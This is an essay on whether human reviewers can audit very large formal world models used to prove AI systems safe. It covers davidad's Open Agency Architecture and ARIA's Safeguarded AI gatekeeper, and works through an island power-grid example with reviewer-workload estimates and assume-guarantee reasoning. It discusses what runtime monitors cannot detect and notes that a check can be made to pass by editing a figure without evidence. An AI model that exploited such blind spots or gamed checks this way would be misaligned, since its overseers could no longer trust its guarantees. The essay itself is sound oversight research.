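# Can people audit a formal world model too large for any one reader?

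## The formal world model and why people must check it

A formal world model describes, in a language with exact mathematical meaning, how an environment behaves and responds to an AI system's actions. Some AI safety researchers want to use such models to prove, before an AI system goes into service, that it will stay within agreed limits. They argue that tests alone cannot give that assurance because testers can try only a finite number of situations and may miss one in which the system fails. A proof covers every situation that the model allows, but only those, so if the model contains an error, the system can be dangerous even when the proof is correct.

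*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of approaches and described three components that its members share: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The safety specification formally states, in the terms of the world model, which outcomes are acceptable and with what probability. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification relative to the model. The strongest guarantees come with a proof certificate, a record that lets a small, simple program confirm that the proof is correct. If no such proof is feasible, the verifier may instead estimate the probability of harm by a method that converges on the right answer as computing time grows.

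Without a world model, engineers can verify only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. Harm comes from the effects of those outputs, so a specification can refer to harm only if a model connects the outputs to their effects.

### A small power grid

Take an island that draws its electricity from a wind farm, a gas turbine and a battery. Every hour an AI controller sets the turbine. A world model for this controller can be a single equation:

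$$s_{t+1} = s_t + w_t + g_t - d_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the energy in the battery at the start of hour $t$, and $w_t$, $g_t$ and $d_t$ are the wind energy, the gas energy and the demand during that hour, all in megawatt-hours. The model also needs limits. The gas turbine supplies at most 50, the wind may supply nothing, and demand never exceeds 60.

The model allows demand to take any value up to 60, without assigning probabilities, and the proof has to hold for every value. Dalrymple and colleagues call this nondeterminism and recommend it for human behaviour in general, because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and readable. The result is an over-approximation, a coarser model that allows every behaviour of a detailed one and perhaps more, so whatever is safe in the coarse model is also safe in the detailed one. It also makes a reviewer's work easier, because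 she can check whether the islanders could ever use more than 60 without knowing when they cook dinner.

The specification requires that a battery holding 40 at the start not run empty within three hours. Suppose the verifier establishes that the controller always sets the turbine to cover whatever demand the wind does not meet, up to its limit of 50. In the worst hour there is no wind and demand is 60, so the battery loses 10. After three such hours the battery still holds 10, which completes the proof.

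But suppose the figure of 60 came from records older than the island's electric cars, and on a cold, still evening demand reaches 75. The battery then loses 25 an hour and is empty after about an hour and a half. The proof is still correct, and a program that rechecked the certificate after the blackout would accept it again. The mistake is one number in the model, and a domain expert, someone who knows the part of the world the model describes, might have caught it. Omissions are harder to catch, because a reader who checks the equation will find nothing false in it. This model contains no power lines, so no specification written in its terms can mention a hospital that a fallen line cuts off.

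Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for how doubt about the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in each step, a property proved over $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in ten thousand per hour, the island's three-hour guarantee holds with probability at least 99.97%, and a guarantee over a full year (8,760 hours) holds with probability at least about 42%. The proof does not supply $\varepsilon$, so somebody has to judge it by examining both the model and the island.

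### The Open Agency Architecture

Anyone can check the island model in a few minutes. Engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, in settings they know well or can control. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that models written by hand will be enough where an AI system deals directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem.

In December 2022 David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, proposed that AI systems write most of the formal world model. His plan, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, begins with "modellers", AI services that turn scientific data and human ideas into a growing formal model. People would have the smaller job of reviewing it, much as programmers read one another's changes before accepting them. To expose errors, some of the services would look for events that the current model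 permits but that a person would find very surprising. A version-control system would record which people had reviewed which pieces, where they deferred to each other and where they disagreed. Other AI services would help people express what they want in the model's language. Training would then produce a plan of action, a verifier would check it against the model, and human representatives would accept or refuse it.

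The name comes from Eric Drexler, whose *The Open Agency Model* starts from tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug. Drexler argues that planning, decision, execution and auditing are already separate in such tasks and should not be merged into one opaque process.

The model would have many levels. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie that davidad proofread, puts quantum chemistry at the bottom and human civilisation near the top. In their example, if a robot in a room is running a chemistry experiment, the model must include enough chemistry to rule out an explosion. Otherwise, the microscopic level can usually stay switched off. Where a science has competing theories, the model would include several of them, and a plan would have to pass under the least favourable one. To write the model, the AI modellers would go through about two million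 scientific papers, only a handful of which contain crucial information.

Of the hypotheses that support the plan, the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is the one that bears on audit. Its first condition is that it is feasible to train a purely descriptive world model that covers enough of the critical dynamics, accurately enough, to end the "acute risk period", the time in which a badly built AI system could cause a global catastrophe. Its second condition is that this same model is "fully understood by a collection of humans", in the way people understand existing science.

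Under that last qualification, a person may reasonably rely on a part of the model that she has never read. Chemists understand chemistry collectively in the same way, and each relies on colleagues, textbooks and other people's experiments for most of it.

davidad concedes that no one will ever fully understand a useful neural network. But people can discard the parts of a machine-learned world model that they don't understand and use the rest. He thinks this would not work for policies, the rules by which a system chooses its actions, because even in a world as simple as the game of Go, the best play goes far beyond what people understand. The hypothesis is therefore a bet that the parts of the world model people do understand will still predict well enough. davidad had once argued against Stuart Russell, a computer scientist with a similar programme, that no formal model can prove anything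 about real effects, because a model is not the same as the world it describes. By 2022 he had come to think that good enough models were plausible, though they would probably need to give ranges of probabilities where single figures would be too precise.

He also expected that if the hypothesis was false, this would become clear before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. That is believable if nobody manages to build a model that people understand, but much less believable if people build a model and wrongly think they understand it, which is the mistake an audit is meant to catch.

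Kolly and Segerie ask for more than collective understanding. They say humans would verify the world model "line by line". A group can meet either demand without meeting the other: a scientific community can understand a theory although no member has read every paper on it, and a team can read every line of a program without seeing what the program will do. People can tell whether they have verified every line, but the work grows with the length of the model, and nothing in the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis requires anyone to do it. An annex to the same explanation, largely davidad's work, describes a more practical unit of review, a small patch that one expert can fully understand.

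### The model as root of trust

By 2024 Dalrymple was directing a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Its founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that lets an autonomous AI system operate only within limits that a proof supports. The thesis also contains the most direct argument for audit. The models have to be treated as ground truth about what may happen where the system is deployed, so they are the "root of trust" for its certification. Teams of humans must therefore audit them, and the modelling language must suit human readers as well as formal methods.

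In computer security, a root of trust is the component that every other check relies on and no other check examines. The island's operator trusts the controller because it has a certificate. She trusts the certificate because a checking program accepted it, and she trusts that program because it is short. Dalrymple and colleagues put such a checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code. She must also trust the claim that demand never exceeds 60, because no program in this chain compares that claim with actual demand on the island. The claim belongs to the trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be right for the conclusion to hold in reality.

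Hence the audit: a human examination of the model's content and assumptions that ends in a recorded judgement on whether to rely on it.

Monitoring at run time is useful, but it cannot replace people checking the model. Both the thesis and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* call for software that compares incoming data with the model and hands over to a backup controller when they do not match. On the island, a monitor would detect demand passing 60 while the battery still held some charge, in time for the operator to disconnect a few large users. But a monitor gives no warning when the first departure from the model is itself the accident. It can also compare only quantities that the model contains and a sensor measures, so it would not detect that the power lines are missing from the model.

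Keeping a model accurate takes continuous work. One possible application Dalrymple lists is updating models of the electricity grid as households install solar panels. He also wants models from different fields to connect, since a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity. Each connection gives the grid model's auditors more to check from outside their field.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes how frontier AI advanced faster than the programme's planners had expected. The programme then dropped its plan to train specialised AI systems. It now aims to produce open-source tools that fleets of AI agents can use to model and verify critical software, hardware and infrastructure, beginning with cybersecurity, according to its current thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). People are still meant to do the auditing, because Ammann expects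 trust to concentrate in the specifications and surrounding assumptions as proof search grows.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues grade a world model partly by how much human checking it has had. Their scale has six levels, ordered by how much safety each would provide if carried out successfully.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and in the way engineers built the system. |
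| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box. |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models. People test whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature. |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps written with the help of machine learning, that human domain experts have fully audited. |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena, with formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws. |
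| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world. |

A probabilistic causal model represents what influences what, and with what probability, so that people can use it to answer questions about the effect of an intervention. The material at levels 2 and 3 may be much the same, but people use it differently.

Suppose a generator has learned from the island's data, and the island's engineers already have a model they trust. The level 2 test measures how much probability the generator gives to the engineers' model. If the result is 20%, the testers may be satisfied, but the other 80% is on models that nobody has examined. Whether this matters depends on the verifier. If it requires safety under every model with appreciable credence, the unexamined models can only make that requirement stricter, and one good model in the set is enough. If it averages over the models, unexamined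 ones that wrongly represent a dangerous action as harmless will lower the estimated risk. In both cases, the test covers only what people have already modeled, and an AI system may be most useful, and least predictable, where no such models exist.

At level 3, experts examine the model that the proof uses. They must read it, but they no longer need an older model to compare it with. Dalrymple and colleagues say that programs written by language models could be at level 2, level 3 or possibly level 4, depending on how much people audit them. Two identical programs could therefore be at different levels if people had audited one more than the other.

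People would still have to check a Level 4 model, even though physics would stand in for the domain expert. The laws of physics do not settle how many electric cars the island has, so somebody would have to check that figure. The authors also expect such models to be immensely difficult, computationally, to produce and verify. A single system can combine levels, using a very strong model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the society around it, and the weaker part then needs auditors most.

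The 2024 thesis is not quite consistent about auditing. It requires teams of humans to audit the models, but the target for its machine-learning work is levels 2 to 4, and a model can qualify for level 2 without a full audit.

### Four meanings of "auditable"

Part of the ambiguity comes from the word "auditable", which proponents apply to certificates, specifications and world models in at least four different senses.

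Sometimes they mean that each part is readable to a qualified person. Dalrymple and colleagues expect language models trained on human-written code to write readable programs by default. But readability depends on the reader's training. The 2022 plan relies on infra-Bayesianism, a theory for reasoning with whole sets of probability distributions. Kolly and Segerie report a claim by Vanessa Kosoy, one of the theory's developers, that only three people fully understand the series of texts that sets it out. A grid engineer who can read the island's equation may not be able to follow the same content in infra-Bayesian notation. Kolly and Segerie suggest that better tools could help, citing AlgebraicJulia, a software project that tries to make similarly abstract mathematics usable by non-mathematicians.

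A model can be readable even if no one has read it. "Fully audited" at level 3 must mean at least that someone has read the model, which a version-control system can record with names and dates.

Reading a formal model from the first line to the last is not enough to understand its consequences. On the island, a reviewer may agree with every symbol in the equation and never work out what three windless hours do to the battery. Consequences are harder to see when models are combined. An epidemiologist may correctly approve the lockdown model and an engineer the grid model, yet a problem arises when a lockdown shifts the evening peak. davidad's search for surprising courses of events is meant to help reviewers understand such consequences, as are the tools Ammann wants for showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

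An outsider, such as a regulator, may also want to trace a guarantee back to its assumptions and contest them. Dalrymple and colleagues base their case for democratic oversight on this. They point out that in other safety-critical industries, a developer must state the assumptions from which it concludes that its system is safe enough, and the regulator and the public can challenge them. If a company keeps its model secret, outsiders can't do this, even if the company's staff have read and understood every line. An outsider doesn't need to read the whole model, but she does need access to it, a record of where its contents came from and, as Ammann adds, good reason to believe that the proof concerns the system actually in use. For example, an islander who doubts the figure of 60 can ask where it came from. If it came from records that predate the electric cars, she has grounds to challenge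 it without reading the rest of the model.

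## How much there is to read and how fast people can read it

Nobody has built a world model on the scale that davidad proposed, so its length is a guess, and most published guesses are about the work of writing it. Kolly and Segerie imagine something between Google Earth and two video games, one of them about building rockets. They reason that AI systems will eventually be able to code a game like Microsoft Flight Simulator quickly, and that extracting a world model from two million papers is only a bit harder. That may be right about writing the model, but people don't have to read a flight simulator's code before trusting it, because players notice errors as they play and those errors do them no harm.

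They also report that davidad believes the project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that cost several billion dollars. A commenter on their explanation finds this very implausible, partly because the commenter understands the plan to require formally verifying everything on the computers involved.

### Sizes of comparable texts

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, is among the largest texts that people maintain by reviewing one another's changes. It had 41.6 million lines at the start of November 2026, of which 31.4 million were code and the rest comments and blank lines, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026).

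Formal mathematics is closer to a formal world model. Mathematicians write it in languages such as Lean, which let a computer check every step of a proof. Lean's community library, mathlib, has between two and two and a half million lines after years of expert work. AI agents have recently produced much longer texts. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a 16-million-line version of a reference work on algebraic geometry that runs to roughly 7,500 pages, or about 2,100 lines per page. The same company's agents had just formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the result has 43.1 million lines, or about 2,900 per page. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues count 715 papers and books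 behind it, or about 60,000 lines per source.

At that rate, two million papers would become 120 billion lines. This is surely far too high, because most of the papers contain nothing crucial and most lines of formal mathematics are steps in proofs, which a description of an electricity grid would not need. If a thousand papers mattered, the same rate would give 60 million lines. It is therefore reasonable to plan for a model of tens of millions of lines, though Ammann wants infrastructure for formal artefacts that could be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far.

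### Rules and tables

A reviewer can't treat all these lines alike. The island's battery equation is a rule, so she can read it, ask whether it is true and work out what follows. If the model also holds a demand limit for each of 2,000 households in every hour of the year, that adds 17.5 million numbers, and she would learn almost nothing by reading them in order. She would do better to ask where they came from, compare their total with the island's meter readings, run a program that looks for impossible values, and check a random sample against household records.

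If she checks $n$ random entries and finds them all correct, she can be 95% confident that less than about $3/n$ of all entries are wrong. After 3,000 correct entries, that bound is 0.1%, which still allows 17,500 wrong entries. These may do no harm if each concerns only one household. But if safety depends on one particular entry, as it did with the island-wide limit of 60, a sample of 3,000 has only about one chance in 6,000 of including it. Reviewers therefore have to find the few numbers on which a proof depends and check them as carefully as they would a rule.

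The Linux kernel's total length also overstates how much people have to read, because several million of its lines are machine-generated lists of hardware addresses for AMD graphics cards.

### Measured reading rates

Software engineers have measured reading rates since the 1970s. Michael Fagan introduced formal inspections at IBM, in which about four people read a piece of code alone and then go through it together in a meeting. In his 1976 figures, both steps went at somewhat over 100 statements an hour. At 125 an hour, four people would spend 64 hours in total on both steps for 1,000 statements, or about 16 statements per hour of human work.

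The best-known later figures come from SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software. In 2006 it published an analysis of 2,500 reviews at Cisco, where 50 developers had reviewed 3.2 million lines of code in ten months. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per thousand lines than average. 87% of the reviews that went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer than average. SmartBear advised reviewers to read no more than 400 lines at a time and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes, because they tire.

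The analysts did not know how many defects the code contained, so they could not calculate a detection rate, the share of defects that a reviewer finds. Some fast reviews may have found little because the code was simple. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk came closer to measuring this rate in 2009, using records from programmers who logged every defect as part of their training. Reviewers who read 200 lines an hour or fewer found more than half of the defects. But they were reviewing short programs of their own, and reading somebody else's model of an ecosystem is likely to be harder.

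Fewer reading rates are available for formal specifications. The notation may not be the obstacle to reading them. Colin Snook and Rachel Harrison compared a specification in Z, a formal language, with the Java program that implemented it, and found little difference in how well people understood the two. Their experiment used a small example, and it tested whether people understood the text, not whether they could judge if it was true of the world.

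Dense mathematics can be far slower to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that mathematicians needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof. Several of them had been checking an earlier version intensively for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Even if one reader could verify the whole proof in three months, she would cover only two pages per working day. Much of this effort was checking the reasoning, which a program can do when the text is formal. But a reviewer still has to judge whether the demand limit suits the island, and she may need days to trace the evidence for one line.

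### An illustrative calculation

The following figures are illustrative. Take a model of 20 million lines, with two readers for every line. Each reads 200 lines an hour and reviews for 1,000 hours a year, about four hours per working day. The first reading then takes

$$\frac{20{,}000{,}000 \times 2}{200 \times 1{,}000} = 200 \text{ reviewer-years.}$$

Two hundred people could finish reading the model in a year. If each cost $200,000, the total would be $40 million, far less than the cost of the Large Hadron Collider.

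Now suppose that AI agents change 200,000 lines a day, every day of the year. To keep up, the project needs

$$\frac{365 \times 200{,}000 \times 2}{200 \times 1{,}000} = 730 \text{ full-time reviewers.}$$

At this pace, the agents change as many lines every 100 days as the whole model contains. By the time 200 people had finished reading the model once, the agents would have made 73 million lines of changes, and much of what the readers had approved would no longer exist.

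Employing 730 people would not be extraordinary in itself. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*, counts 3,021 developers who contributed to that one release, 807 of them for the first time. But many contribute only a little, and the count doesn't show how many could review other people's work.

The answer changes in proportion to each assumption, so the most uncertain assumptions matter most. The number of readers and their working hours are each unlikely to be off by more than a factor of two or so, but the reading rate could be off by a factor of ten. At 20 lines an hour, the first reading takes 2,000 reviewer-years, and keeping up takes 7,300 people. A full inspection by Fagan's method, at 16 statements per person-hour, would take about 1,250 reviewer-years if every line were a statement. But if three quarters of the model is tables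 that reviewers only sample and test, the first reading takes little more than 50 reviewer-years.

The daily volume of change is the least certain figure of all.

### How fast AI systems write

Ammann cites MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI, as an example of what agents can already do. In it, the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to need 2 to 17 weeks of human engineering. If two people each read the result at 200 lines an hour, they would spend 160 hours in total, or four 40-hour weeks. So even when AI writes a program, careful review can take about as much human time as writing it by hand.

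Newer results are much larger. Earlier in 2026, an AI system called Gauss completed a formal proof about the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions, writing over 200,000 lines in two weeks, according to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*. In August, dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. Axiom's 43.1 million lines took 24 days. The table shows how many reviewers would be needed if agents changed a world model at those speeds and the other assumptions stayed the same.

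| Source of the writing speed | Lines per day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing (EPFL) | 14,000 | 50 |
| Illustrative example | 200,000 | 730 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | 1,200,000 | 4,300 |
| Finite simple groups (Axiom) | 1,800,000 | 6,600 |

The fastest of these projects produced more than a hundred times as many lines per day as the slowest. Part of the difference comes from running more agents at once, so anyone who can pay for more agents can raise the rate further.

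The line count of a formal proof is an imperfect guide to how much people would need to read in a world model. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that about 2.5 million of the proof's 13 million lines are generated boilerplate. The rest contains 29,511 theorems and some 533,000 supporting lemmas, but mathematicians can leave most of that text unread because Lean has checked the proofs. Lean's immediate feedback on whether a proof works also helps agents write quickly. An agent that proposes a new limit on electricity demand gets no such feedback, so it may work more slowly, and people will need to read a larger share of what it writes.

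The volume of change is also the assumption that the project's managers can control most easily. With 100 reviewers and the same reading rate, they could accept about 27,000 changed lines a day. At that limit, agents as fast as Axiom's could submit only 1.5% of what they can write. The managers would have to keep to the limit while people waiting for an updated model pressed them to raise it.

### Fields with few experts

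Having 730 reviewers is of little use if they know the wrong subjects, because an expert on one level of the plan, such as quantum chemistry, can't replace an expert on another.

Infra-Bayesianism is the extreme case. Kosoy reportedly said that only three people fully understood the series of texts on it. Suppose 1% of the model requires that understanding. Agents then change 2,000 such lines a day, and reading them all twice takes 20 hours, enough work for seven full-time reviewers. With only three available, the queue grows by about 1,200 lines a day, however many chemists and engineers the project hires. Two of these three people would also have to read each change. They have probably learned much of the subject from one another, so the second reading is less independent than it looks.

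Kolly and Segerie call this shortage a significant obstacle to a large international project. Its managers could train more people, which takes years, or accept a single reader. They could also hold back changes to that part of the model, or replace it with a simpler over-approximation that more people understand. The last option may be the best, although it makes some safe plans impossible to prove safe.

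Qualified auditors can also be scarce in large fields. Thousands of engineers understand electricity grids, but the audit needs engineers who can also read the modelling language and are willing to spend half their working time checking what machines wrote. Ammann hopes that better tools will let a small team audit the work of a much larger number of agents by directing people's attention to what matters most. Such tools could shorten the queue for the three specialists, but someone who understands the mathematics would still have to make the judgement.

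### Whether people can judge formal statements at all

The calculation so far assumes that a person who reads slowly enough will usually judge correctly. One objection in the discussion of davidad's plan is that people evaluate formal statements badly even when the statements are only a few hundred lines long. If so, adding readers may not help much, because they could all approve the same mistake.

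One objection to a formal safety specification also applies to the world model. People don't already have a formal specification in mind, so they can gain confidence in one only through informal judgement. The objector asks why they shouldn't skip the formal statement and rely on that judgement directly.

davidad replies that informal judgement is itself full of errors. People disagree with one another, and the same person may give different answers about situations that ought to count as equivalent. A formal statement, in his view, does not have to capture everything people value. It only has to be strict enough to limit some of the most important harms and secure a minimum of good outcomes. He compares this to law, where increasingly precise rules about what is forbidden seem to have helped reduce the harm people do.

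That is a good reason to want formal statements, but it doesn't show that people can read them. davidad gives three reasons to hope they can. One is that the best formal descriptions might be surprisingly short, because the world may have natural concepts that let a few lines describe a great deal. The recent formalisations don't settle this, since their thousands of lines per page are mostly proof. If he is right, there would be much less to read. A first reading of a 200,000-line model would take only two reviewer-years, though each line might take longer to read, as is often the case with compact mathematics.

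He also points to Google, where he says at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines of code. Google researcher Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues, however, reported in 2018 that the median change there had one reviewer. Even so, Google shows that volume alone does not make human review impossible. At the rates in the example, two billion lines would take 20,000 reviewer-years, and the company has spread the work over many years and tens of thousands of engineers. But those engineers also wrote most of the code, so the number of readers grew with the number of writers. Everyday use of Google's software also reveals errors that reviewers missed, whereas nobody can test a model of a global catastrophe that way.

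The third ground is help from AI assistants, but davidad warns that reading a language model's explanation cannot replace understanding the formal text, because such explanations are often untrue.

Neither side offers a measurement. Snook and Harrison's result is weak evidence against the objection, since their readers understood Z about as well as Java. The island's missing power lines are weak evidence for the objection, because a reader can understand the equation and still not notice that the lines are missing. Researchers could test the objection more directly by planting known errors, including omissions, in a few hundred lines of a formal model and asking domain experts to find them.

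### A model that keeps learning

Another objection is that a model may change faster than people can study it. A model that an AI system learns from experience may be an enormous, unlabeled data structure, and understanding it would be a research project. By the time the researchers finished, the system would have learned more. They would have to pause it repeatedly to study the changes, while competitors who did not pause moved ahead. If such a system revised its model five times a second, it would make 432,000 edits a day. At one minute per edit, checking them all would take about 2,600 full-time reviewers.

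A formal world model of the kind davidad wants avoids the worst of this. Its parts have names, and a proof refers to one fixed version. Learning can continue in a separate copy while people review proposed changes before they enter the official model.

But a change can make an untouched line false. Suppose the island lays a cable to the mainland, and an agent adds the cable to the model as a new component. The unchanged battery equation is now wrong because it leaves out imported electricity. A reviewer who reads only the new lines will miss this error. If reviewers must reread three old lines for every changed one, the project needs 2,920 reviewers instead of 730.

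Fixed versions also go out of date, as the island's limit of 60 did. If reviewers need a year to approve each new version, the controller will always rely on a description of the island that is at least a year old.

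## Dividing the model into parts one expert can check

No one can read 20 million lines in a reasonable time, but a reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour can finish 2,000 in ten hours. Engineers build large systems from modules, which are parts with a stated boundary that people can read and test separately. Modellers can build a world model this way too. An epidemiologist would then read the module on infections and a power engineer the module on the grid, and neither would have to learn the other's subject.

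Dividing the model into modules helps only if each expert can approve her module without reading the others and the separate approvals support a conclusion about the whole model.

### From boundaries to a conclusion

Modellers first decide where one module ends and the next begins, and the best boundaries are those that few quantities cross. On the island, they could put electric cars in the grid module or in a separate transport module. If owners charge their cars whenever electricity is cheap, prices and charging affect each other every hour, and a reviewer who saw only one side would understand little. The port is easier to separate, because the grid engineers need to know only how much fuel arrives and how much power the cranes draw.

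The modellers then write an interface contract for each module, stating what the module assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if those assumptions hold. The grid module might assume that demand changes by at most 5% from one hour to the next, and guarantee that supply meets demand in every hour. The contract can be much shorter than the module. Abadi and Lamport explain in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) that one component usually relies on only a few properties of another, which are far simpler to write down than its full behaviour.

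A program can check a proof that the module meets its contract, which means that its equations imply the guarantee whenever the assumption holds. An expert still has to judge whether those equations describe the real turbine and cables.

Finally, someone derives a property of the whole from the contracts alone. Suppose module $M_1$ supplies an input to module $M_2$. Write $A$ for an assumption and $G$ for a guarantee. The simplest assume-guarantee rule is:

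$$\frac{M_1 \models G_1 \qquad G_1 \Rightarrow A_2 \qquad M_2 \models (A_2 \Rightarrow G_2)}{M_1 \parallel M_2 \models G_2}$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies", and $\parallel$ means that the two modules run together. The conditions above the line are that the first module satisfies its guarantee, that this guarantee implies the second module's assumption, and that the second module satisfies its own guarantee whenever its assumption holds. If all three are true, so is the statement below the line: the two modules together satisfy the second guarantee. Only the middle condition involves both modules, and a person or program can check it without examining the inside of either.

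### A lockdown and an electricity grid

Dalrymple gives no figures for his example of a lockdown that changes electricity demand, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the island has bought a turbine that can meet the highest demand, 60 megawatt-hours in an hour, without wind power. The turbine can raise or lower its output by up to 3 megawatt-hours (5% of 60) from one hour to the next. The operator keeps the battery for emergencies, so the engineers leave it out of their proof. They prove that supply always meets demand if demand changes by at most 5% an hour.

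The epidemic module includes lockdowns. People who stay at home get up later and switch on their kettles and heaters at about the same time, so the module allows electricity demand to change by up to 15% in an hour. An epidemiologist checks this limit against records of earlier lockdowns and correctly approves it. An engineer also correctly approves the grid module.

The contract check then compares the two figures. A change of at most 15% can still exceed 5%, so the middle condition of the rule fails. A program can report a specific case in which demand rises from 40 to 46, the turbine adds 3, and the island is 3 short. Neither reviewer made a mistake or could have found the conflict by reading her own module more carefully.

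The engineers could now let the battery cover the shortfall and prove the guarantee again. The epidemiologists could look for evidence that 15% is too cautious. But the quickest way to make the check pass is to replace 15 with 5 in the epidemic module, whether or not the new figure is true. Reviewers should therefore treat a tighter guarantee as a new claim about the island and ask for evidence.

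A failed check does not prove that the island is in danger. Perhaps changes of 15% happen only at night, when demand is 20. The turbine can follow a change of 3, but the contracts leave out the time of day. Some rules for combining contracts have a similar weakness. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* shows that several rules experts had used successfully on large systems cannot prove certain true statements about two components together, even in quite simple examples. In such cases, reviewers have to write more detailed contracts or study the modules together.

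Suppose the epidemic module's contract covers infections and hospital admissions but leaves out electricity. The grid module takes its demand from a third module, on households, which guarantees that demand changes by at most 4% an hour. An expert has checked that figure against ten years of meter readings, but those years included no lockdown. The contract check passes because 4% is less than 5%. When a lockdown comes, demand rises by 15% and the island runs short of power as before, but this time no check gave a warning.

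The 4% limit holds only while people keep their usual hours, but nobody wrote that down as an assumption. A contract check covers only written assumptions, so the program didn't look for a module that guarantees usual hours and didn't report that none exists.

### When modules depend on each other

In the lockdown example, the epidemic affects the grid but not the other way round. In reality, a blackout might drive people into a few heated halls, spread the infection and bring on another lockdown. If the model includes this feedback, the grid module guarantees that there is no blackout if demand is steady, and the epidemic module guarantees that demand is steady if there is no blackout. Both guarantees can be true even when there is a blackout and demand is unsteady, so together they don't rule out either.

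Abadi and Lamport use two tiny programs to show when the conclusion is justified. Each program repeatedly copies the other's number, and both numbers start at 0. Each program keeps its number at 0 forever if the other does, and both numbers do stay at 0. But each number will also eventually become 1 if the other does, and neither ever becomes 1.

The difference is that "always 0" can fail only at a particular moment, while "eventually 1" fails without any such moment. For "always 0" to fail, one of the programs would have to violate it first, which is impossible because each violates it only after the other has. Logicians call a property that can fail only at a particular moment a safety property, even if it has nothing to do with danger.

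For $n$ modules that interact hour by hour, let $A_i(t)$ mean that the assumption of module $i$ holds in hour $t$, and $G_i(t)$ that its guarantee does. Let $P(t)$ be the property that people want for the whole. The rule has three conditions, which must hold for every hour $t$ and, in the first, for every module $i$:

$$A_i(0) \wedge \dots \wedge A_i(t-1) \Rightarrow G_i(t)$$

$$G_1(t) \wedge \dots \wedge G_n(t) \Rightarrow A_1(t) \wedge \dots \wedge A_n(t)$$

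$$G_1(t) \wedge \dots \wedge G_n(t) \Rightarrow P(t)$$

If all three hold, $P(t)$ is true in every hour. The first condition means that each guarantee holds now if the module's assumption held in every earlier hour. Hour 0 has no earlier hours, so the guarantees must hold there without any assumption. By the second condition, the assumptions then hold in hour 0 too, so the guarantees hold in hour 1, and so on. The $t-1$ is the side condition that prevents false conclusions. In Abadi and Lamport's formulation, a guarantee must stay true at least one step longer than the assumption behind it. If the first condition ran up to $t$ instead, each module's guarantee could depend on the other's in the same hour, and the argument would be circular.

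This matters most for promises of recovery. Suppose the power station can restart once the port delivers fuel, and the port can unload fuel once it has power. Each module's guarantee that it will eventually recover if the other does is true, yet after a blackout neither recovers. A deadline exposes the problem. If the power station has to be running by hour 6, the rule requires the engineers to prove that it will be, using only what the port has done by hour 5, and they will find that they can't.

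### Combining different kinds of model

These examples move in hourly steps, but epidemiologists often use differential equations, in which time is continuous. In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) give assume-guarantee reasoning a general mathematical form that covers both kinds of model. It also covers partially observable Markov decision processes, which describe an agent that acts under uncertainty and sees only part of its surroundings.

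For a module that moves in steps, let $s$ be its state, $i$ its input, $u(s,i)$ its next state and $v(s)$ the output that other modules see. Capucci and Myers require two things:

$$\varphi(s) \wedge \alpha(i) \Rightarrow \varphi(u(s,i)) \qquad\qquad \varphi(s) \Rightarrow \gamma(v(s))$$

If the state is safe ($\varphi$) and the input meets the assumption ($\alpha$), the next state must also be safe. A safe state must produce an output that meets the guarantee ($\gamma$). The output depends only on the present state, and an input can affect only the next state, so the definition already includes the one-step delay.

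They require a separate certificate for the wiring, the plan of which outputs go to which inputs. To certify it, someone must show that the modules' guarantees, together with what the whole system assumes about the outside world, imply every module's assumption. The modules' guarantees must also imply the guarantee of the whole system. If the wiring and all the modules pass, the combined system is certified too, and modellers can use it as one module in a larger system. This helps an audit because domain experts can check the modules while someone else checks the wiring.

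Their new result concerns stability. A system is stable in their sense if a small disturbance pushes it only a little way from its normal state and it returns when the disturbance ends. Engineers can prove this with a Lyapunov function, a quantity $\varphi$ that is zero in the normal state and positive everywhere else. They have to show that

$$\dot\varphi \le \alpha(a) - \kappa(\varphi)$$

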